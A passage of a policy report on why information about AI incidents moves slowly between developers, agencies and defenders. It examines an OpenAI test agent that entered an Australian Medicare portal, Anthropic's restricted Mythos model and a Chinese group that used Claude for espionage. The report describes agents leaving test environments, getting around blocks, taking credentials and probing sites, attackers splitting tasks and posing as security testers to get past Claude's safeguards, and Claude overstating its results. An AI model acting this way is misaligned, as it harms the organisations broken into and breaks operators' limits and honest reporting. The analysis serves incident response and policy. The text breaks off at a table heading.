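# Barriers to sharing information between AI developers, government agencies and cyber defenders during AI incidents

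## Who knows what in an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which someone misuses, attacks or steals an AI system, the system acts without authorisation, or people find that it has a capability that puts others at risk. Several were reported in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that models had escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked real organisations, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). On 3 December, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian agency that helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure, reported intrusions involving AI agents across government and critical infrastructure, according to Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026). An agent is an AI model connected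 to software tools that let it take actions such as running commands or logging in to a website.

The people who most need to know about an AI incident are defenders, meaning anyone who protects a network, especially the operators of power and water systems, hospitals and banks. They seldom have the facts themselves. The evidence is split among the company that runs the model, government agencies, and whoever the agent or attacker broke into. Most of the leading developers are American, so most of the relevant laws and agencies are American too.

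### The parties and their vantage points

A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, can use its logs to find out who opened an account, what the user typed, how the model responded and which tools it called. The developer cannot tell from those logs whether a password the model guessed gave access to anything, or what the attacker later did without using the model.

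Developers may also hold logs that no person has read. Johnson reported that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have happened over the summer. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models under test, because there is too much data for people to go through.

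The developer cannot see what attackers do with a model they run on their own machines, which anyone can do if the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are free to download. *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Meserole's testimony to Congress, raises concerns about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can copy the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Once someone releases the copy openly, no company is in a position to notice its misuse.

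The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence, which includes intercepted communications, and produces cybersecurity advice; NSA (2026) lists both under a single mission. It may therefore know which foreign group is behind an intrusion, or that a group is planning one. Its unit for AI security works with industry, but NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page gives the unit's purpose as protecting national security systems and defence contractors, which does not cover a town's waterworks, for example.

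CISA has the widest view of victims because it hears from both federal agencies and private operators. It describes itself as the country's cyber defence agency and the national coordinator for critical infrastructure security. A single hospital may see only one odd login, but if ten hospitals report theirs, CISA can recognise them as a campaign.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models. Many of their developers have voluntary channels to the government that include CAISI, as Meserole noted. CAISI may therefore learn what a model can do long before any defender does, though it cannot see activity on anyone's network. Recent federal documents call it CAISSI because the government now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI. Some experts consider that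 label more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

Companies in a sector pool threat information through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which see what their members choose to send. Each defender sees the logins, running programs and outgoing traffic on its own network.

Suppose that a foreign group uses a commercial AI agent to break into a regional power company. The developer has the commands that the agent issued, but may not know whose network they reached. The power company can see a strange login at 3 a.m., but has no reason to think that an AI model was involved, let alone whose. The NSA may know the group. Any two of these pieces of information would be far more useful together than separately, but no party can combine them until another shares what it has.

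### Four kinds of incident

Official definitions of an AI incident do not yet agree. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories: attacks on an AI system, where AI is the object, and harm from misuse or malfunction, where AI is the subject. These categories are useful for writing response manuals but less useful for working out who must tell whom, because different people hold the facts in a misuse case than in a malfunction. The second category also requires that harm has occurred, so it excludes a model that has hurt nobody yet but plainly could. Dividing incidents into four categories works better for deciding who must share information.

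**An attacker uses a model.** Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to stealing its data. Fairly unskilled criminals have sold ransomware that AI wrote for them. Before defenders need to know which model was used, they need details they can search for, such as network addresses, malicious files and the flaw the attacker is exploiting. US law calls these details cyber threat indicators.

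**A developer's own agent enters someone else's system.** *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, calls this a control incident. It defines the term as one or more agents taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits an operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection).

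The agencies also distinguish control incidents, where an AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where an information system is the target. One event can be both. NSA names three forms the harm can take: agents may bypass restrictions to reach systems they should not, move sensitive data out, or exploit a flaw to gain access.

Here the victim first needs to know that the incident happened, on which machine and when, and whether the agent has stopped. The victim may not have noticed anything, and the developer may be the only party able to tell it. The October guidance, which is voluntary, asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify government, share information publicly, and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them.

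**Someone compromises a model or its safeguards.** Raunak and Cihon give as examples model theft, training data poisoning, prompt injection, and the corruption of software or hardware on which a model depends. Because many organisations build products on a handful of models, defenders urgently need to know which versions and products are affected and whether to disconnect them. A stolen model cannot be recalled, so after a theft they need to know instead what the thief could do with it.

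**A model turns out to have a dangerous capability.** The standard example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, which GovTech described as able to find and exploit software flaws. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capability, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its models, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI. Defenders in such a case have no intruder or malicious file to search for. They need to know what kinds of system the model can break, and how long they have before attackers get an equally capable one. CyberScoop's June 2026 article *Intel agencies* put openly available models six to eight months behind those of the leading companies.

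### Sharing, reporting and response

Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response all pass these facts on, and people often use the three terms interchangeably. The table shows how they differ, following the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

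| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, usually ahead of any particular event | After a defined event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Several ways at once | Usually one way, from company to authority | Depends on the event |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping the authorities aware, and oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |

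A developer that tells its rivals about a new way to bypass safeguards is sharing information. Notifying a state regulator after a break-in is reporting, which the law usually requires, with deadlines that vary by statute. Shutting down the AI agent involved and working out what it accessed or changed is incident response.

Unlike reporting, sharing depends on trust. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will hold back if what they say in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report, or expose them to penalties, lawsuits or loss of competitive position. It wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, with near-misses left mainly to voluntary channels. A reporting law would bind the Forum's members, so its preference for narrow duties is not surprising. But its argument is plausible, and it applies to any company whose lawyers review what it discloses.

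A developer's report to an authority does not by itself warn a hospital whose software has the same flaw. If the authority lacks the permission or the staff to pass the warning on, a developer could meet every reporting deadline without defenders learning of the flaw. The Forum makes a related point, that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond.

### Why speed matters

Whoever finds a new software flaw usually tells the software's maintainers in private. The maintainers write a patch and publish it at about the same time as the flaw, and thousands of organisations then have to install it. Attackers try to get in before the patch is installed. AI speeds up attackers more than defenders, at least for now. Finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it are easy to compress into fewer steps, according to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). Checking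 alarms, coordinating teams and repairing live systems are harder to compress because that work involves many people and connected machines.

The best numbers come from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they measure. One of them, Rapid7, measured the time between a flaw's publication and its listing in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers are already using. In its report on 2025, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. Rapid7 attributes the drop to AI and automation, but the figures alone cannot establish the cause. They also record when CISA listed a flaw, which may be some time after the first attack.

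Attackers exploited a 2026 flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models, within 36 hours of the public advisory, according to Security Boulevard's *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative* (2026). The same article cites an estimate that attacks now begin, on average, seven days before anyone publishes the flaw. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could heavily skew that average. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, public advisories come too late for many victims, and early warning can come only from someone who already sees the attack: a developer reading its logs, an intelligence agency, or another victim.

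Intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that frontier models would transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." NSA and CISA officials signed the statement. CyberScoop pointed out that it did not specifically cite classified sources. That leaves a hospital's security chief, for example, with a warning but little information to act on.

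Faster warnings will not help everyone. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 possible flaws, of which 1,587 proved to be real and of high or critical severity. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed roughly 530 of those to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, according to Aspen Digital. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A defender who learns of an unpatched flaw can still disconnect the affected machine or watch it more closely, but only if the warning has enough detail to identify the machine.

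### How far a message may travel

Even a willing sender usually wants some control over where a warning goes next. Security teams handle this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that the sender puts on a message. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only, such as the people in a meeting.
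- TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows recipients to tell colleagues in their own organisation who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER extends this to the organisation's clients, again where they need to know.
- TLP:GREEN permits circulation within the wider security community, but not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The October guidance on control incidents carries this label.

Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels are a convention, enforced mostly by people no longer confiding in those who ignore them. They do not make a document classified or give protection from a lawsuit, but they can still block a warning. If a developer sends CISA a list of likely victims marked TLP:RED, the official who reads it is not permitted to forward it to the companies on the list until the developer agrees to a looser label.

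### The five barriers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects companies that exchange cyber threat indicators, but much of what matters in an AI incident is not clearly an indicator. The protections also depend on a stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Legal exposure is another barrier, since a developer that tells a victim what its agent did may be giving the victim evidence for a lawsuit. Antitrust law and commercial interest also discourage sharing, because rivals worry about which exchanges are legal and companies are reluctant to publicise their failures. Classification keeps what the intelligence agencies know from most of the people who run hospitals and power grids, because they lack the clearance to read it. The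 last barrier is institutional. CISA is still recovering from major workforce cuts, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026). *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the NSA is reorganising, which leaves the future of its centre for working with industry unclear. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the question of who is responsible for what among the tasks for future work.

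## Three incidents and where the information stopped

Three AI incidents from 2025 and 2026 left enough of a public record to trace who knew what, and when. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and the government heard about it in September. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model with unusual hacking ability to selected organisations, not including CISA. In September 2025 Anthropic caught spies using its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. The Australian case has by far the fullest record, because a senator asked for the government's correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages of it.

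### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website popular with academics, gives totals for health spending and drug subsidies.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to a company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and then moved on to the Medicare portal.

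That sequence comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs events from the released emails and text messages. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a small blog's digest of the press coverage, fills some gaps. It credits the Guardian for the dates when Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency, and first asked OpenAI for details. Most dates in the table are in Australian time. Most reports give 18 June as the date the agent got in because it was still that day in the United States.

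| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the Medicare portal. Nobody notices. |
| July | OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI starts going back through its older test runs. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has written up the Medicare incident internally. |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public. It also tells the Victorian health department about a separate case. |
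| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox. |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the flaw is real. The agency's security chief alerts other technology executives. |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw. Services Australia tells the Signals Directorate. |
| 18 September | OpenAI tells the New South Wales crime statistics bureau about another case. |
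| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute find out. |
| 22 September | Services Australia asks OpenAI for details. Officials hold a technical briefing with the company. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public. OpenAI tells the Institute of Health and Welfare. |

Ninety-seven days passed between the break-in and the announcement. For about 54 of them nobody knew, OpenAI included. OpenAI then had the incident on file for at least 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, and the last 14 days belong to Canberra. (Bot Mutiny counts 84 days from break-in to email, by setting an American date against an Australian one. Within a single time zone it is 83.)

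No sharing law would have shortened the 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the evidence in its own logs. It found it only because the Hugging Face breach prompted a search through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By early October, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on that search, using about 7,000 dedicated processors to work through some 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI has since said that its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare activity and paged a member of staff. If so, the longest part of the delay would not happen again, but this is OpenAI's assessment of its own system.

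The 29 days are harder to excuse. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI held off because it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave an Australian parliamentary committee the same reason on 6 October and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

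Many organisations also want to establish the facts first, which is reasonable because a vague warning can send a security team looking for the wrong thing. But for those four weeks, OpenAI knew about a vulnerability in a government server that the government was unaware of. Anyone else who found it could have exploited it. A two-line message in August naming the server would have let Services Australia take the portal offline while the investigation continued.

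OpenAI's message sat in an inbox for the first day and a half of Canberra's 14 days. Albanese complained that OpenAI had written to a public mailbox instead of contacting the government directly (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI replied that it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical help. The complaint is partly fair, and Kwon later accepted that the company should have used more channels. But Services Australia asks outsiders to send security tips to that mailbox, and an outside researcher who had found a bug would have written to the same address.

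The response may have been slow because the email looked like a bug report. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability", and the security team handled it as one by putting it in the queue, waiting out the weekend and then checking whether the flaw was real. That process is sensible for tips from strangers, many of which turn out to be nothing, but it is slow for a company's admission that its own agent has already been inside the server. A separate channel for such admissions, or a subject line that clearly identified the email as one, might have saved several days.

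OpenAI's choice of inbox explains little of the delay after 15 September. Services Australia had confirmed the flaw and told the Signals Directorate, but neither the prime minister's office nor the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard for about four more days. The published accounts give no reason. Services Australia also did not take up the offer of a briefing and "supporting evidence" in OpenAI's email until 22 September, if the Guardian's date is right. By then, according to Information Age, government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

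A meeting earlier in September between Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was another missed chance to share the information. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Marles said Altman did not mention the incident. Nobody has shown that Altman knew about it at the time.

Some of the information did move fast. OpenAI's email had enough technical detail for Services Australia's staff to confirm the flaw by their second working day on it, and the Signals Directorate heard the same day. Albanese went public two days after the technical briefing. Australian agencies had not detected the break-in themselves, and Kwon agreed under questioning by the committee that it might never have come to light without the email.

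### What OpenAI told Australia, and what it left out

In its five-paragraph email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created "a small test file", which it then read back. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

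On 28 September OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to this version, the model had run commands and retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials. OpenAI still said that the model had not accessed individual patient records.

So after a month of investigation, the account was still wrong, at least on the point a defender would act on first. A security team that learns an intruder has taken credentials, such as passwords or keys, will change them at once and check where else they work. If the team is told that none were taken, it may reasonably do other things first. OpenAI may have corrected itself in private before the 28th, for example at the technical briefing. Even then, Services Australia would have worked from the wrong version for 12 days.

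OpenAI also told Services Australia about only one website when it knew of more. OpenAI says the mid-August review had identified activity at four Australian bodies. It told two of them on 10 September, a third, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, on 18 September, and the fourth, the Institute of Health and Welfare, on 24 September. The four agencies answered to three governments, and each knew of at most one of the cases. An official who had seen all four together in August would have had good reason to treat them as a national matter rather than a bug in a statistics page.

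The Institute of Health and Welfare waited longest. OpenAI said the activity there had not met its disclosure thresholds because the data the agents obtained seemed to be public already. It did not say what the thresholds are. But agents had also tried and failed to get around the Institute's access controls. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found public traces of agents probing the Institute's site in May and June with standard attack techniques such as SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a web form. It linked this activity to groups of agents that others had already traced to OpenAI.

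A failed break-in is a near-miss, and the Frontier Model Forum wants the sharing of near-misses to be mainly voluntary. Because the decision was left to the developer in this case, the Institute, which was the target, was the last to learn of the attempts, on the day the public heard about Medicare. Whatever stopped the agent in June might not stop a more capable one, so the Institute could have used the warning.

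What the agent did inside the Medicare portal is still in dispute. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government described a hack that reached both public and non-public files. Albanese said the agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public files after finding a way around blocks that kept refusing its requests. Marles compared the data to something behind a fence that was not particularly high, and said the agent had climbed it without being asked to. He also called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

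Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, offered a more ordinary explanation after examining archived copies of the portal's code. For over a decade the portal had needed no login. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also switched on guest access, which signs in any visitor automatically. The site's own code sent requests for Medicare statistics to the guest address, so the agent may simply have gone where the website directed it. The same code listed internal file names that any visitor could read. The files that Albanese said the agent had written to the server could have been chart images, which the portal had generated each time a chart was requested since at least 2018.

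This reading looked stronger when the article appeared on 25 September, before OpenAI had said publicly that the model ran commands and retrieved credentials. An open guest address could explain how the agent got in, but it would hardly explain the commands or the credentials. A chart image also doesn't fit OpenAI's description of a test file that the model created and then read back. The archived code does show that the site was poorly secured, so "hack" may suggest more skill than the agent needed. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated".

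The agent's activity logs would probably settle the matter, but as of late September neither OpenAI nor the government had released them. The minister Katy Gallagher told reporters that until the briefing on 22 September, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing on the government's own server. A victim in that position has to rely on the developer's account of what happened, and OpenAI changed its account.

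Of the five barriers, weak institutions are the best supported by the evidence here. OpenAI had no settled practice for telling a foreign government that its agent had broken in, and Services Australia had no quick route from a shared inbox to the people who coordinate national cyber security. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers both sides, with separate parts on companies' reporting obligations, escalation procedures and information sharing between agencies. The government is also considering a mandatory reporting regime, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome one.

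Nothing released so far shows that lawyers held the email back, so legal fear is only a guess at OpenAI's real motive, though a natural one. The aftermath may do more to make companies afraid of sharing information than anything that came before it. Albanese said the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and the next company in OpenAI's position will know that before it decides what to put in its first email.

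The idea that commercial embarrassment held information back is also conjecture, though slightly more evidence supports it. OpenAI had not made the Medicare breach public before Albanese did. Smalley and Greig noted that it did not confirm its part in the Hugging Face breach until five days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Both silences are consistent with a company hoping to avoid headlines, or with one that thought the victim should speak first. OpenAI has also sent notices about misbehaving agents to more than 100 organisations worldwide, which it would not have done if it only wanted to keep things quiet. Neither antitrust law nor classification appears in the story.

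### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had to decide who should know what Claude Mythos Preview could do, and who should get to use it, before attackers had anything similar, although there was no victim to notify. It decided against a public release and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave more than 40 companies and organisations access so they could test and repair their systems first. The partners it named at the launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks.

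Several parts of the US government also had the model or were trying to get it. CISA did not have it, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

| Party | Position in April 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing members | Had access and were testing their own systems | Axios |
| NSA | Was using the model | Axios |
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Was testing the model | Reports that Axios repeated |
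| Treasury | Was negotiating for access | Axios |
| CISA | Had a briefing on the model's capabilities but no access | An Anthropic official for the briefing, two unnamed sources for the lack of access |

CISA and Anthropic both declined to comment on the story, so the claim that CISA lacked access rests on two unnamed people. The claim that CISA was briefed comes from Anthropic itself, which gave the briefing. The claims are consistent, and both are probably true.

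Through the briefing, CISA learned early, and from the developer itself, that a model of this kind existed and roughly what it could do. This was quicker than in the Medicare case, where OpenAI kept a known flaw to itself for a month. But a briefing covers only what the developer thought to test. With access to the model, CISA's staff could have tried it on the equipment that worries them, such as the controllers that open valves in a water plant, and told operators which products to disconnect or watch. The NSA could run its own tests, but protecting water plants is outside its AI security unit's stated purpose. Security teams at power companies and banks usually look to CISA for help deciding what to fix first.

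Any of those teams outside Glasswing could learn from Anthropic's public description of the model to expect faster attacks, but not where. For anything more they depended on the members, and how much that helped depended on what the members were looking for. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation uses the model to find a flaw in software it supplies, the patch protects every hospital that installs it, whether or not the hospital has access to the model. If a bank finds a mistake in its own network setup, only the bank benefits. Axios' sources said that organisations with access were mostly searching for flaws in their own networks. That use generally helps outsiders least, although for a software company the two kinds of search overlap.

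There is still a good argument for the restriction. Attackers can use a list of unpatched flaws as instructions, and a model that can produce such a list is roughly as dangerous. Every extra organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak, and maintainers were already struggling with the flaws that Anthropic had found. These are good reasons not to publish the model, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from the national cyber defence agency, which handles secret vulnerabilities as part of its job.

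The reason CISA was left out is unknown. The Trump administration had spent a year cutting the agency's capacity, but Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had slowed CISA's efforts to get access. The NSA was using the model even though it belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so hostility between the company and the government may not be the explanation. Anthropic may not have offered CISA access, or CISA may not have asked for it. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies, which suggests that agencies were getting the model through case-by-case bargaining.

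That bargaining is the only barrier the evidence supports. The developer decided who got access, no public rule required it to include CISA, the agency that warns everyone else, and nobody in government had ensured beforehand that it would. Classification may also have been a barrier if the NSA learned things from the model that it could not pass on to CISA or the companies CISA helps, but no source reports that this happened.

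### Espionage through Claude

Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, in mid-September 2025 and published a report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, on 13 November. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude to target roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. To get past the model's safeguards, they claimed to work for a security firm doing legitimate testing and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

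Anthropic says that over about ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, privately notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. If that is accurate, victims heard within days of the discovery, whereas Services Australia waited at least 29 days. Anthropic may have been faster partly because it was reporting somebody else's crime. It had less to be embarrassed about than OpenAI did, and it had a familiar procedure to follow, since technology companies have been telling customers about state hackers for years.

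Anthropic's report does not name the victims or the authorities, and "as appropriate" leaves unclear whether all thirty targets got a warning or only those the group had entered. A warning would still matter to an organisation that fought off the first attempt, because it could face another.

Everyone else waited two months for a report that described the intruders' method but gave few details they could use. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. A company that had never heard from Anthropic could have used these to search its own records from September for the same intruders. Outside researchers also had no way to check Anthropic's account, and some suspected that the company was advertising its model's capabilities.

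Anthropic's report contains part of the answer. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools and used hardly any malware of its own. Fingerprints of those tools would have set off false alarms wherever a company's own security staff were using them legitimately. Beaumont said existing defences would probably detect such tools anyway, which implies that the missing indicators did limited harm. Network addresses could have been more useful, because they could have linked intrusions at separate organisations to the same group. But attackers change addresses often, and this group had good reason to do so once Anthropic began banning its accounts. A list of addresses would therefore have been most useful in September, and by November it would mainly have helped people looking for old break-ins.

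So the missing appendix matters less than what Anthropic shared privately in September, and with whom, which the public record does not show. If the authorities received addresses and account details at the time, they could have warned other likely targets without Anthropic publishing anything. If they received just a description, only the organisations that Anthropic contacted itself were warned.

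The report was more useful to other AI developers. It described how the group had talked Claude into helping with a false story about security testing, which a rival company could look for in its own logs. It also included the unflattering detail that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its results and claimed to have passwords that did not work.

Any explanation of why Anthropic left out the indicators is conjecture. It may have wanted to protect an investigation, or to keep the group from learning how it had detected them. Victims may have asked for discretion, and an intelligence agency could have asked for silence, although there is no public evidence that one did. The lapse in the 2015 Act's protections probably had little to do with the omission. The protections lapsed at the end of September 2025, but Anthropic's ten days of private warnings fell mostly, perhaps entirely, before then.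 Congress revived the protections on 12 November, the day before the report came out, and they mattered little for a report without indicators.

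## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The 2015 Act lets American companies voluntarily share a defined class of technical information about cyber threats with each other and with the government, and shields them from some of the legal consequences. Congress passed it after a series of intrusions that included the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, recounts. Earlier bills had met public scepticism about how the government handled people's privacy, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin will push for 'long-term' reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026). In return for legal protection, the Act therefore requires companies to remove irrelevant personal details before they share information.

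The Act's protections depend on what information is shared, regardless of how urgent the warning is. A developer is protected only if its message fits definitions that Congress wrote in 2015, long before AI models could break into computer systems.

### The definitions

The definitions are now in section 650 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Definitions*, 2024). A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and those that "solely" involve breaking a consumer term of service or consumer licence.

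A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a network for weak points
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself, or odd activity that suggests one
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker through
- malicious command and control, meaning the remote use of someone else's system
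- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of any data that left the system
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

A defensive measure is anything applied to a system that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability, such as a filter that blocks a malicious file. The definition excludes measures that damage or break into another party's system without its consent, so hacking back does not qualify.

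Most of the AI cases depend on the meaning of "security control". Section 650 defines it as the management, operational and technical controls that protect a system and its information against an unauthorised effort to harm them. A vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat such a control.

Section 650's definition of an information system names industrial control systems, including the programmable controllers found in waterworks and power stations, so a warning about them is eligible under the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the definitions more narrowly and states that they do not explicitly capture operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

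### From the logs to the government

Suppose a developer suspects a customer of using its model to attack a hospital. Under 6 U.S.C. § 1503, the developer may monitor its own systems for a cybersecurity purpose, but it may monitor the hospital's systems only with the hospital's written consent.

The developer may then share indicators and defensive measures with the federal government or any "non-Federal entity", even if another law would otherwise prohibit it. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) describes that term as including state, local and tribal governments, private companies and academic institutions. The description does not mention foreign governments, so OpenAI's email to Services Australia probably fell outside the Act, whatever it contained.

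Before sending anything, the developer must remove personal information that is not directly related to a threat and that it knows at the time identifies a specific person. The developer can keep the email address that the attacker used to open the account, but should normally remove the names of patients whose records the model copied. It can have someone review each indicator or use software that removes such information automatically.

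A company must also choose where to send the information. It can share with other companies by any means. For sharing with the government, section 1504 of the U.S. Code sets up a process inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which takes indicators by email, web form or automated feed. The two exceptions to this process are follow-up messages about an indicator the company has already shared and a regulated company's messages to its federal regulator.

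Section 1505 of the U.S. Code, *Protection from liability*, bars lawsuits over sharing with the government only if the company shared in a manner consistent with the DHS process. CAISI is in the Commerce Department and does not regulate developers. The NSA is in the Defense Department, which section 1504 bars the president from choosing to run a second process. A developer that emails an indicator only to CAISI or the NSA therefore probably lacks protection from lawsuits, though it keeps other protections. Developers may well think of these agencies first, because CAISI tests frontier models and the NSA follows foreign hackers. The list of routes also omits telephone calls, so a careful lawyer would want the developer to follow any urgent call with an email to CISA.

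Writing to CISA first should, in principle, cause little delay. The Act requires DHS to pass automated submissions in real time to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and to pass on other submissions as quickly as practicable. However, the Intelligence Community's Office of Inspector General found that neither the Treasury nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence received indicators through the automated system in 2023 or 2024.

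A company that meets the conditions gets these protections:

- Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against it over the sharing or receipt of the indicator, and over the monitoring that produced it.
- The exchange does not count as an antitrust violation, within limits.
- Nobody can obtain the indicator through federal or state freedom of information laws.
- Giving the indicator to the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.
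- Regulators may not use the indicator to take enforcement action against lawful activities, although it may inform new cybersecurity rules.
- Federal officials may use it only for listed purposes: cybersecurity, specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, serious threats to children, and certain crimes, including computer fraud and espionage.

A recipient outside the federal government must obey any lawful restriction that the sender places on a cyber threat indicator, which may give a Traffic Light Protocol label more force than it has as a convention. The Act's liability protection covers sharing details of an incident but does not cover liability for the incident itself. The Act does not override contracts or create a duty to warn anyone.

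### Six AI cases

The table applies the definitions to six things a developer might want to tell somebody.

| What the developer has | Is it an indicator? |
|---|---|
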